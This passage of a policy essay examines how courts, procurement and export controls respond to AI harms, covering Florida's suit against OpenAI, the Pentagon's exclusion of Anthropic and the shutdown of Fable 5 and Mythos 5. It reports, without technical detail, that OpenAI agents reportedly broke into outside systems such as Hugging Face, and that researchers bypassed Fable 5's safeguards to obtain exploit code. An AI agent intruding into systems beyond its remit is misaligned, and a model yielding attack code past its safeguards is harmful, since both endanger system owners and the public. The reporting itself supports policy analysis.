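The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, avoids part of this argument by expressly counting software as a product. It also lets courts order companies to disclose evidence, and presume that a product was defective or that the defect caused the harm when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. A claimant must still show that the defect or the causal link is likely, so a history like the one OpenAI describes in Raine could defeat a claim in Europe as well.

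### Florida's suit against OpenAI

Governments can also sue. On 1 June 2026 Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, filed a case against OpenAI and Altman personally. Hindustan Times' *How Florida Took the Lead in Battling Big Tech* calls it the first civil suit by a US state against the company. Uthmeier's office had already opened a criminal investigation after prosecutors read the chat logs of the accused Florida State gunman. The state thus had evidence that a bereaved family would probably have needed months of litigation to obtain.

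The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) has ten counts. Four rely on Florida's Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act, a general consumer-protection law. They allege unfair, unconscionable and deceptive conduct, as well as the collection of data from children under 13 without parental consent. Five make the kinds of claim found in private injury cases: negligence, gross negligence, defective design, failure to warn and fraudulent misrepresentation. The last count alleges a *public nuisance*, meaning conduct that harms the health or rights of the community as a whole.

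In June Florida asked for damages, civil penalties of up to $10,000 for each wilful violation, and permanent orders against the practices it described. The state says tens of thousands of its children under 13 use ChatGPT. If a court counted one violation for each of 20,000 children, the maximum penalty would be $200 million. That would be small relative to the company's value, which the state puts at more than $850 billion in its complaint.

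OpenAI moved the case to federal court, arguing that the data claim referred to a federal children's privacy law, and in July Florida asked for the case to be returned to state court, according to WQCS's *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon* (2026). The federal judge found that she lacked jurisdiction and sent it back, Mealey's reported on 10 September in *Judge Sends Florida’s Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (2026).

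On 28 September Uthmeier asked the state court for a temporary injunction, an order that would bind OpenAI before any trial. WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* (2026) lists six things the state wants OpenAI to stop doing:

- developing any AI model without independent third-party guardrails and approval;
- offering ChatGPT to minors in Florida;
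- collecting data from children under 13 without proper notice;
- misrepresenting how safe and accurate ChatGPT is, or failing to warn about it;
- claiming that ChatGPT has human attributes it lacks;
- letting ChatGPT prolong conversations to keep users engaged.

The request about new models goes well beyond the June complaint, which did not expressly ask for any limit on development. It also relies on different evidence, which has little to do with children talking to a chatbot. According to *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026), the motion cites OpenAI agents that broke into or probed outside computer systems, including the model-sharing platform Hugging Face and an Australian government health portal.

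Florida's lawyers also cite Altman, who had recently agreed in public that AI companies need to control the pace of development. They argue in the motion that OpenAI's leaders "have asked the government to tie them to the mast." But agreeing that a whole industry should slow down is different from agreeing to stop alone. OpenAI replied that it wants to work with states on policies for the entire industry, and pointed out that it had paused training of its most capable models three days before the motion.

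That pause makes the request look less urgent, but OpenAI can end it whenever it chooses. An injunction would take away that choice.

To win a temporary injunction in Florida, a party ordinarily has to show that it is likely to win the case, that it faces irreparable harm that money could not remedy, and that the order would serve the public interest. The requests about minors and safety claims fit this test fairly well because they closely match the conduct in the complaint. The development request fits it badly. The consumer-protection law covers "trade or commerce", and OpenAI can argue that training a model it has not yet sold is neither, and that Florida has no authority to regulate work done in California. The judge would also have to decide who counts as an independent third party and what standard they should apply, details that a legislature normally settles.

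The motion was undecided when FOX 13 published *Florida attorney general asks judge to halt new OpenAI model development* in late September. Coverage in late October still described it only as a request.

### When a lawsuit works as direct intervention

A lawsuit is normally a liability response, but Florida's case shows that the kind of response depends on what the claimant asks for. The same ten counts could lead to several different kinds of government action.

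| Remedy Florida seeks | When OpenAI would feel it | Closest response |
|---|---|---|
| Damages | After trial or settlement | Liability |
| Civil penalties for breaking consumer law | After trial or settlement | Regulatory (enforcing an existing rule) |
| Truthful safety claims and notice about children's data | As soon as the court orders it | Regulatory |
| No ChatGPT for minors in Florida | As soon as the court orders it | Direct intervention |
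| No new models without outside approval | As soon as the court orders it | Direct intervention, close to a licensing system |

A law-firm note published by Mondaq similarly describes the motion as a shift from oversight and investigation to direct judicial involvement in how a frontier AI company may operate. If the judge grants the development request, a state court will have created something like a licensing system for one company that no legislature has voted for. Unlike the ban on minors, this would affect users far outside Florida.

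Private claimants can ask for similar orders. Habib's parents want damages and restrictions on children's access to ChatGPT until an independent party has verified its safety. But a state has clear advantages. Its consumer law expressly allows it to seek injunctions for the public, it can ask for penalties without proving that ChatGPT caused any particular death, and it can run a criminal investigation at the same time. An official who wants to stop a product but has no regulatory power to do so may therefore find that going to court is the quickest way to do it.

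Going through the courts also provides a safeguard that an executive order lacks, since a judge has to be persuaded before any measure is imposed. But judges see only the parties and evidence in front of them. They are poorly placed to weigh how halting one developer would affect its competitors, or to supervise technical conditions for years afterwards.

### Alternatives to suing

Ordinary tort liability, which lets injured people sue for damages, has the advantage of already existing. Congress has passed little AI legislation, and Ryan Clarkson, a lawyer who sues AI companies, tells Axios that firms like his can act almost as "private attorneys general" in the meantime. Lawsuits also bring out evidence. Without the Raine lawsuit, the public would probably not have heard the claim about 377 flagged messages, and OpenAI would have had less reason to change how ChatGPT treats teenagers.

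The great weakness of leaving the response to courts is that they are slow and erratic. More than a year after the Raines sued, nobody outside the case can say whether their main allegations are true. A settlement may pay one family well but leave the next to prove everything again, as happened when Character.AI settled. Liability can also penalize a company for monitoring its users. The Raines rely on records that exist only because OpenAI did so, and a competitor that monitored nobody would have no such records to hand over.

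A *safe harbour* is meant to remove that perverse incentive by protecting developers from some lawsuits if they submit to outside audits against a published standard. SB 813, a bill introduced in California in 2025, proposed a version of this, with a legal defence for developers certified by state-approved private bodies. An auditor can examine a product before anyone is hurt, and a company can build to the standard without guessing what a jury will later think reasonable.

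However, the protection depends on the quality of the audit, and developers would choose and pay their auditors, who might compete by being lenient. AI products also change often. If the Raines are right about February 2025, a certificate issued that January would have covered a chatbot whose rules on self-harm changed within weeks. Full immunity would then leave the parents without a claim, even if the audit had missed the defect that contributed to their son's death. A weaker safe harbour would avoid the worst of these problems. Certification would create a presumption that the company took reasonable care, which claimants could rebut by showing that the company hid something or altered the product afterwards.

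*No-fault compensation* pays injured people from a fund, without requiring proof that anyone was careless or that the product was defective. The United States has done this for vaccine injuries since the 1980s, with money from a tax on each dose. A fund financed by a similar levy on AI companies could pay families within months and spare them a public fight over their child's private messages. It would also pay victims when a developer is bankrupt, or when nobody can tell which of several firms was to blame.

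But a no-fault fund still has to decide which deaths a chatbot caused, the hardest question in these cases. The vaccine scheme partly avoids this question with an official table of injuries, which it presumes a vaccine caused if they appear within a set time. Nobody could write such a table for suicide, which has many causes and is common among people who have never used a chatbot. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of its weekly users, or more than a million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Some of them will die by suicide whatever ChatGPT does. A fund that paid for all those deaths would be closer to life insurance than to compensation for AI harm, while one that investigated each death would resemble a court. A flat levy would also charge careful and careless developers the same amount.

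No-fault compensation therefore suits harms whose cause is easier to establish, such as the deletion of a hospital's records by an AI agent. For deaths like Raine's, tort liability is better for now, because the two sides disagree about basic facts and a court can make OpenAI produce the evidence.

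## Procurement: excluding or keeping an AI supplier

A government that uses an AI system can respond to harm as a customer, without waiting for a court to decide who was to blame. But in the two main American examples, the government did not exclude a supplier because its product had caused harm. The Defense Department hired xAI days after its chatbot Grok praised Hitler. In 2026 the department excluded Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, over a disagreement about contract terms.

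### The buyer's options

An American agency has roughly five options after an AI product causes harm. The table gives the usual federal rules, though individual contracts can differ.

| Step | What the agency has to do |
|---|---|
| Stop new orders | Very little, beyond buying any minimum it has promised; it can let an option to renew lapse |
| Suspend use | Switch off its own staff's access, or issue a stop-work order (usually for up to 90 days) and cover the supplier's extra costs |
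| Demand changes | Get the supplier's written agreement under standard commercial terms; if the supplier is in breach, the agency can set a deadline to fix the problem |
| End the contract | Pay for work done and reasonable closing costs, or prove that the supplier failed to perform |
| Exclude the supplier | Give notice and a chance to respond: after the fact for a temporary *suspension*, before a final decision for a *debarment*, which usually lasts up to three years |

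Suspension and debarment apply across the executive branch, and the rules allow them only to protect the government, not to punish. They also affect subcontracts. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), a ruling in Anthropic's favour, cites a rule that generally bars contractors from giving a debarred firm a subcontract worth more than $45,000. The rule exempts commercial off-the-shelf products, which could be a large gap for AI because many contractors buy a chatbot as an ordinary subscription.

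Two supply-chain laws also let officials exclude a supplier. Congress passed Section 3252 out of concern that hostile actors could tamper with military computer systems. It lets the defence secretary exclude a supplier from national security systems. The secretary must first consult procurement officials, find in writing that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, and explain to Congress which alternatives he considered. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA) normally requires officials to notify a supplier before excluding it, but lets them act first if national security is urgently at stake.

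Neither law fits an accident well. Both concern the risk that someone will sabotage or otherwise interfere with a product, but a model can cause serious harm without any interference. After an accident, an agency would probably have to rely on the ordinary steps in the table.

### Grok's antisemitic posts and two federal buyers

On 8 July 2025 Grok posted antisemitic remarks on X, praised Adolf Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI apologised and blamed a code change that was live for 16 hours and made Grok echo users' extremist posts. The posts were abhorrent, but nobody has shown that they caused a particular injury or disrupted any government work.

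On 14 July, six days after the posts, the Defense Department announced an agreement with xAI worth up to $200 million, alongside similar agreements with Anthropic and Google. It later told NBC News that several frontier models had produced questionable outputs, and that such risks did not justify excluding the models from its prototype work.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that other agencies can use, was more cautious for a while. Wired reported in August 2025, based on internal emails and staff accounts, that GSA had been preparing to offer Grok to federal agencies but dropped xAI after the posts. On 5 August, GSA added OpenAI, Google and Anthropic to its list of approved AI suppliers, but not xAI. GSA gave no public reason, so the link to the posts depends on what its staff told reporters.

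Wired reported later that month that a senior GSA official had told staff to restore Grok "ASAP" on the White House's instructions. On 25 September, GSA announced that each agency could have Grok for 42 cents until March 2027.

For about two months, then, the Defense Department was buying from xAI while GSA held back. This could be justified, since a department testing prototypes can tolerate failures that would be unacceptable in an assistant for ordinary office staff. But neither agency published that reasoning, and the reported White House instruction explains GSA's reversal more simply than a new assessment of Grok would. The Defense Department kept going even when Grok caused clearer harm. On 12 January 2026, the day Ofcom opened its investigation into sexualised images on X, the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced that Grok would join the department's networks.

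### Anthropic's designation as a supply-chain risk

The Defense Department's dispute with Anthropic arose from a contract negotiation, not from any harm caused by Claude. It is also separate from the export-control order that later took two of Anthropic's models offline. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024 under terms that ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the department, which now calls itself the Department of War, asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two, arguing that Claude was not reliable enough for such work.

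On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply-chain risk or obtain Claude without restrictions under the Defense Production Act, a law that can compel firms to supply the government. These threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Claude is a danger to the armed forces and the second that it is essential to them.

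After Anthropic refused, President Trump told every federal agency on social media on 27 February to stop using the company's technology. Departments that relied on it had up to six months to do so. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Agencies began to comply within hours. The federal personnel office blocked access to Claude the same day, and the State Department told staff to cancel everything involving Anthropic as soon as possible.

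Hegseth then formally designated Anthropic under both supply-chain laws on 3 March. Two days later, the department ordered its staff to remove the company's products within 180 days.

Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March because challenges under FASCSA go directly to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington. The other suit, filed in California, covered Section 3252 and the announcements of 27 February. In the California case, Judge Rita Lin granted a preliminary injunction on 26 March that blocked all the measures before her. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the FASCSA designation while it considered the case. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation* quotes the judges comparing "a relatively contained risk of financial harm" with judicial interference in military supply during a war. The United States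 was then fighting Iran.

| | Section 3252 and the wider bans | FASCSA |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court, California | D.C. Circuit |
| Interim ruling | 26 March: measures blocked | 8 April: stay denied |
| Main ruling | 27 August: measures unlawful | 25 September: designation upheld, 2–1 |
| Position in late November 2026 | Permanent injunction | In force; request for a rehearing pending |

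On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The government opposed the request on 18 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to grant it, because the court has reversed pro-government rulings by smaller panels in three major cases since 2018. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, describes such requests as usually unlikely to succeed, but this one as more promising because one judge dissented and the two courts disagree.

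For now, the Defense Department can remove Claude from its systems and stop contractors from using it in their work for the department. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) notes that the September ruling does not bar Anthropic from the rest of the federal government.

### Why the two courts disagreed

The disagreement arises partly from the wording of the two laws. Section 3252 concerns the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system. Lin held that this means covert acts, so a supplier that openly insists on contract terms doesn't qualify. FASCSA covers "any person" who may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the majority counted Anthropic's own training of Claude as manipulation, because the training restricted what the model would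 do. The judges accepted that the company's motives might be noble, but motives are irrelevant on this reading.

That interpretation is hard to limit, because every AI developer trains its models to refuse some requests. Any developer could count as a supply-chain risk once an official wants something its model won't do. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer asks whether the same logic would cover a cloud provider that threatens to cut off a customer for not paying. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought the law did not cover a contractor that enforces its restrictions honestly and openly.

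The courts also disagreed about the facts, and differences in statutory wording can't explain that disagreement. Lin found that officials had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for criticising them in public. The D.C. Circuit accepted that the criticism was protected speech but found that the failed negotiations, not the criticism, had caused the designation.

Lin's finding seems better supported for the announcements of 27 February. Hegseth accused Anthropic of "arrogance" in his post, and in the memorandum behind the later designation, the official Emil Michael complained about the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The department also kept negotiating. On 4 March, the day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Anthropic that the two sides were "very close".

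### Limits on exclusion

Neither court questioned the government's freedom to buy from someone else. Lin's injunction expressly did not require the Defense Department to use Claude. Notice & Comment, a Yale law journal's blog, points out that the department could have ended the relationship through ordinary procurement channels but instead used a law that is rarely invoked.

Hegseth's ban on all commercial dealings went much further. Taken literally, it would have forced a company that sells boots to the army to stop using Claude in its accounts department. The government conceded that this part of the order had no legal basis. Under these laws, an agency can control what contractors use in their work for it, but not their unrelated business.

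The government has a stronger case on a narrower point. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argues that the department faces too much operational uncertainty if a critical supplier reserves control over lawful military uses. This is a good reason to choose a different supplier, and perhaps to keep Claude out of weapons systems that contractors build, but it does not justify removing Claude from civilian agencies.

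Lin also found that officials should have given Anthropic notice and a chance to respond. The main concern in the memorandum was that the company could disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Anthropic presented undisputed evidence that it cannot access a model once the department has installed it, and the government later dropped the claim. A short exchange of letters beforehand could have corrected this mistake. The D.C. Circuit excused the lack of notice because war was approaching, and relied on the possibility that Anthropic could influence future versions through training and updates.

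After an accident, officials who exclude a supplier at once may misunderstand how its product works, but if they wait for the supplier's response, staff may go on using a dangerous system. Officials can avoid most of this problem by suspending use first, then hearing from the supplier before any wider exclusion.

### Is procurement a mild response?

Losing a government contract can cost a large AI developer little in direct revenue. Anthropic's Defense Department agreement was worth at most $200 million over two years. Its 2025 deal with the General Services Administration offered Claude to all three branches of government for $1, so cancelling it would have cost Anthropic almost nothing in fees.

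The indirect losses can be much larger than the lost contract. Anthropic told the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California that the full set of restrictions would reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". Even if the loss were only $2 billion, the Defense Department agreement, worth no more than $100 million a year, would account for at most a twentieth of it. The rest would be lost business from other customers, chiefly contractors afraid of losing their own government work. Anthropic had an interest in giving a high estimate, and no court has tested the figure.

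More than 100 businesses contacted Anthropic with concerns, and many defence contractors considered dropping Claude. One partner with a multi-million-dollar annual contract switched to a competitor for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, which is unrelated to defence.

But Anthropic was not widely abandoned. The government pointed to press reports of the company's revenue growth in April and June. Lin gave these little weight because her injunction had by then blocked the broadest measures, which is a fair objection, but the FASCSA designation remained in force throughout. Anthropic also carried out one of the largest stock-market listings in history in November, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. This probably means that a large developer can survive exclusion from defence work, but nobody knows what a lasting ban on dealing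 with any defence contractor would have done. A smaller supplier with mainly government customers might not survive even exclusion from defence work.

Excluding a supplier also causes problems for the buyer. The Defense Department gave itself six months to replace Claude and needed Anthropic to keep supplying it in the meantime, despite treating it as a security risk. The department used Claude to support operations in the Iran war after the talks had collapsed, according to a CNBC report cited in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Contractors had to find out where they had built Claude into their products, and some had to redesign them.

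A government can also become dependent on an excluded supplier again when the supplier releases a new model. In April, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model unusually good at finding security flaws in software. Within weeks, news outlets reported that the National Security Agency, part of the Defense Department, had begun to deploy it. Michael said in November that Anthropic was "definitely" still a supply-chain risk, and that the department did not use Claude for "war activities".

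Scholars of innovation policy use the term "lead-user" for a government that shapes a technology by adopting it early. Such a government has influence over its supplier only while it can credibly threaten to leave. A department can easily suspend a product after an accident if it already has a second approved model and has tested its work on that model. A department that has built its operations around one model may have to keep using it, even if the law allows it to stop.

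## The US order that took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two AI models that Anthropic had released three days earlier. Anthropic shut both down worldwide within hours. The Defense Department's earlier designation of the company as a supply-chain risk had mainly affected military work, but after this order nobody outside Anthropic could use the models.

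The US issued the order in response to a report that researchers had found a way around one model's safeguards. Nobody has reported any resulting harm, whereas the break-in at Hugging Face a month later was a real intrusion. The discovery was at most what the OECD calls an AI hazard, so this is one of the cases in which a government reacted to a scare.

### From launch to shutdown

Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), both use the same underlying model, and it can find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5 had strong safeguards against such uses and was open to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive cybersecurity.

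Researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic and its main cloud supplier, then got round Fable 5's safeguards. The model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, phoned the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, according to Fortune (2026). *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026) reports that officials also consulted the National Security Agency about the findings and felt they had "proof".

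Accounts of the next few hours conflict. NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act* reports that senior officials spent about a day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily. But a source familiar with the company told Fortune that Anthropic had received no earlier warning. According to an Anthropic source in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), the government called at 1 p.m. on Friday 12 June and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" without further details.

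David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Officials described the order as a last resort, according to Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026).

Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, at 5:21 p.m. It required the company to obtain a licence before exporting either model or releasing it to any foreign national, including US residents and Anthropic's own employees. The letter threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for failing to comply, according to the Miami Herald. Users had lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 p.m.

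### How access returned

On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, which Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes. It dropped Mythos 5's licence requirement for a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Fable 5 stayed blocked. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time".

The model with fewer safeguards therefore came back first. This makes some sense, because Commerce could vet a short list of organisations but not the general public.

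The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide the next day. Mythos 5 remained available only to American organisations that the government had approved, according to ABC News' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026).

By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, though it also blocks harmless programming requests more often. The company promised the government earlier access to future models and their safeguards, faster warnings about serious bypasses, and computing power for joint research.

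### Why an order about foreigners affected everyone

Export controls require a company to get permission before it sends certain goods, software or technology abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, administers them. If an item needs a licence, the company has to apply and wait, and officials can refuse.

Under the *deemed export* rule, when a company releases controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States, the release counts as an export to that person's home country. An engineer in California may therefore need a licence to show controlled designs to a French colleague in the same office, unless the colleague is a US permanent resident.

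BIS can immediately impose a licence requirement on a single company by sending it an "is-informed" letter. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that Commerce has often used these confidential letters to restrict semiconductor exports to China, usually to particular customers. The letter to Anthropic, by contrast, covered every foreign person in the world.

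The order covered foreigners in the United States as well as those abroad, so blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough. Anthropic had no reliable way to check each user's nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. The order did not restrict Americans, so an American who wanted to misuse Fable 5 lost access only because Anthropic couldn't tell him apart from a foreigner.

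### Whether using a hosted model is an export

Customers send prompts over the internet to servers that run Fable 5 and get answers back, but they never receive the model itself. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) distinguishes three things Commerce might have been trying to control, and the legal case for each is different.

| What Commerce might control | Who would be affected | How well export law fits |
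|---|---|---|
| The model's weights | Foreign employees who can handle them | Best, since the weights are the technology itself |
| Dangerous outputs, such as attack code | Foreign users who receive them | Arguably, if the output is information needed to develop or use a controlled item |
| Any use of the hosted model | Every foreign user | Poorly, under Commerce's earlier guidance |

The legal dispute is mainly about the last row. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that answering a prompt does not "release" the model's technology, because the user never sees its weights, architecture or source code. BIS said in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, cites three BIS opinions from 2009 to 2014 that did not treat remote use of cloud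 software as an export unless technology or source code was transferred.

Commerce could reply that a developer can copy a model by sending it a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers, which is called *distillation*. Anthropic has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. The essay in Harvard Law Review responds that programmers can partly reconstruct source code from the version of a program that a computer runs, yet the deemed export rule expressly excludes that version. Distillation may be a good reason to change the rules, but it doesn't show that they already cover ordinary use of a chatbot.

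Controlling the models' outputs would avoid the argument about release, since the user plainly receives the answer. But the letter restricted the models as a whole and did not specify which controlled items their answers would help anyone develop.

The letter's two stated legal grounds cause further difficulties. The first is a power to set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second is the risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported abilities gave Commerce some factual basis for the second ground. But the letter required licences worldwide, even for civilians in countries such as Canada, and the firm says a worldwide requirement on this ground has no precedent.

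The letter did not clearly cover hosted access. *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, from the think tank IAPS, notes that the letter referred to "sending or taking" the model out of the country. Anthropic read it broadly, which was sensible given the threatened penalties. The second letter supports that reading, because customers' foreign employees would hardly have needed an exemption if the order covered only the transfer of weights.

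In January the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote use of controlled technology. Mayer Brown takes the bill as a sign that BIS lacks this power today. The bill suggests this but doesn't prove it, since legislators sometimes pass a law just to remove doubt.

Rozenshtein called the government's legal authority plausible, but he wrote that the day before Bloomberg published the letter. The letter makes the government's position look weaker, because it names no controlled item and relies on a provision about particular countries to impose a worldwide restriction.

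Legion, a legal-technology company that used Fable 5, sued the US government on 23 June, as The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026) reports. It argued that Commerce had exceeded its powers under the export-control statute, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). Commerce lifted the controls a week later, before any court had ruled on that question, and the judge may have had nothing left to decide.

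### How serious the danger was

The government's fear was reasonable in principle, because if someone could remove Fable 5's safeguards, a hostile state might get much of what Anthropic had reserved for trusted users of Mythos 5. Semafor's *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* reports that officials were also worried about China copying the model. Sacks claimed that the bypass made a "cyber weapon" operable. S&P Global (2026) reports that the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee in July that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks.

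Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) called the order a misunderstanding. It said that the bypass was narrow, that the vulnerabilities were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them too. It also argued that no frontier developer could release a new model if the government applied the same standard to everyone.

Anthropic later tested this claim about other models. Several less capable models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, could also write the same exploit code. If these results are right, attackers could still get almost everything they lost when Fable 5 went offline from other models.

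The results come from a company with an obvious interest in them, but the government has not published evidence against them. Anthropic also says that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's own testing body, found both the old and new safeguards extraordinarily strong.

A narrow bypass can still be a sign of a broader one, and on 12 June officials had had little time to check. That made a pause of a few days defensible. Eighteen days is harder to justify, because officials could have checked the main factual dispute fairly quickly by giving the same tasks to other models.

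### What the shutdown cost

Anthropic said Fable 5 was deployed to hundreds of millions of people. Most of them could presumably switch to another model, including Anthropic's older ones, which the order did not affect. Companies that had built products on Fable 5 had a harder time. Thubron reports in *A legal tech startup is suing the US government* that Legion said each day without the model eroded its ability to survive. That claim may be exaggerated, since Legion is a litigant and the model had been on sale for only three days.

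Axios reports that allied countries also lost cyber capabilities. The organisations that used Mythos 5 were looking for flaws to repair, so the shutdown interrupted defensive work as well as any possible attacks. Their loss is also hard to connect to the Amazon report, which concerned safeguards on Fable 5.

Anthropic lost sales of its newest products, and its foreign employees lost access to the models. Rozenshtein points out that Anthropic might have needed some of those employees to fix the problem. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that some users complained that Fable 5 performed worse after it returned.

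The damage to trust may last longer. Martin Chorzempa, a researcher at the Peterson Institute, told Axios that customers would now expect the government to be able to cut off future models from OpenAI and Google as well (*Anthropic export ban sounds alarms for AI industry*, 2026).

William Reinsch, who once ran American export controls, also argues in CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* that strict controls encourage buyers to switch to foreign products and encourage other countries to develop them, as happened with encryption and commercial satellites. He thinks loose controls are dangerous too, because technology leaks to rivals, and he doubts that any technical fix is permanent.

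### Reasons, hearing and criteria for lifting

The order worked quickly as an emergency measure. Users lost access to Fable 5 less than five hours after the letter arrived. Commerce got this result because one company controlled access to both models and chose to obey at once.

The procedure was much weaker. American courts have long let officials act first in a real emergency, for example by seizing rotten food, if the owner can contest the decision afterwards. But owners need to know the reasons for a decision to contest it. Anthropic says the letter gave no specific details of the security concern and that the government offered only verbal evidence. Duncan (2026) reported in the Washington Post on 18 June that there was still no official explanation.

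Both sides agree that officials spoke to Anthropic before sending the letter, so the company had some chance to argue its case. But the new safeguards took more than two weeks. If the 90-minute deadline is accurate, Anthropic could not have fixed the problem in time and had to either withdraw the models or wait for an order.

No independent body reviewed the decision beforehand. Kessler said an is-informed letter does not need approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications. Court review is also limited because the export-control statute exempts Commerce's decisions from the law normally used to challenge federal agencies.

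The criteria for lifting the order were also unclear. On 18 June four members of the House, two from each party, sent Lutnick a letter with twelve questions. They asked what would persuade Commerce to restore access, who would decide, and whether the department had tested other models against the same standard (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026).

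In his second letter, Lutnick cited "significant progress" and Anthropic's commitment to work with the government on protocols and standards for releases. Unlike a new safeguard, a promise about future releases has no bearing on whether Fable 5 is safe, so its appearance in the letter suggests that Commerce may have used the shutdown to bargain for wider cooperation. But Anthropic says some of its commitments reflect earlier work with the government, so it may have been willing to make them without the shutdown.

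The lack of clear criteria also encouraged suspicion about the government's motives. Sacks denied any connection with the Pentagon dispute, but Hegseth publicly celebrated the order. Rozenshtein reports that the government had no plans to restrict other models with comparable cyber abilities. This does not prove that officials were punishing Anthropic, but the accusation would have been much easier to answer if the government had published its reasons and tested other models the same way.

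### The request to OpenAI

On the day of Lutnick's second letter, the government also got OpenAI to restrict access to a new model, without issuing an order. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* says that the company limited the model to a small group of trusted partners at the government's request. The Next Web (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that the government approved customers one by one. TechSpot reports that two White House offices had raised concerns and that the criteria for choosing customers were unclear.

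This approach was less disruptive because OpenAI knew about the restriction before launch and no customer lost a product they were already using. It also fit better with an executive order of 2 June, which set up a voluntary system for developers to show the government new models up to 30 days before release.

However, companies may feel less free to refuse a voluntary request two weeks after a competitor has lost its best models. Kessler told Congress that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the voluntary route. An informal request also gives customers and competitors even less to challenge than the letter to Anthropic did, because there is no formal decision. OpenAI said that such reviews were not sustainable, according to Axios.

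### What a better emergency power would need

Anthropic, Rozenshtein and several members of Congress wanted clearer rules, though they did not agree on the details. Days before the order, Amodei had argued that the government should be able to block a model if outside testing finds unacceptable risks, with protection against political favouritism. Kessler was less keen and said he did not think more regulation meant more national security.

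An emergency power should be based on a statute that expressly covers access to hosted models. The Remote Access Security Act might provide this, but it would not be enough alone. A law that only widened the meaning of "export" would still restrict access by nationality, which is a poor predictor of who will misuse a model. It would be better to let officials restrict a dangerous capability for all users.

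The law should also say how much danger justifies an order. Anthropic and several partners have proposed scoring a bypass by how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to find. A regulator should not simply adopt a standard written by the companies it supervises, but the first criterion is essential, so officials should have to compare the model with others already available. CAISI could run the comparison.

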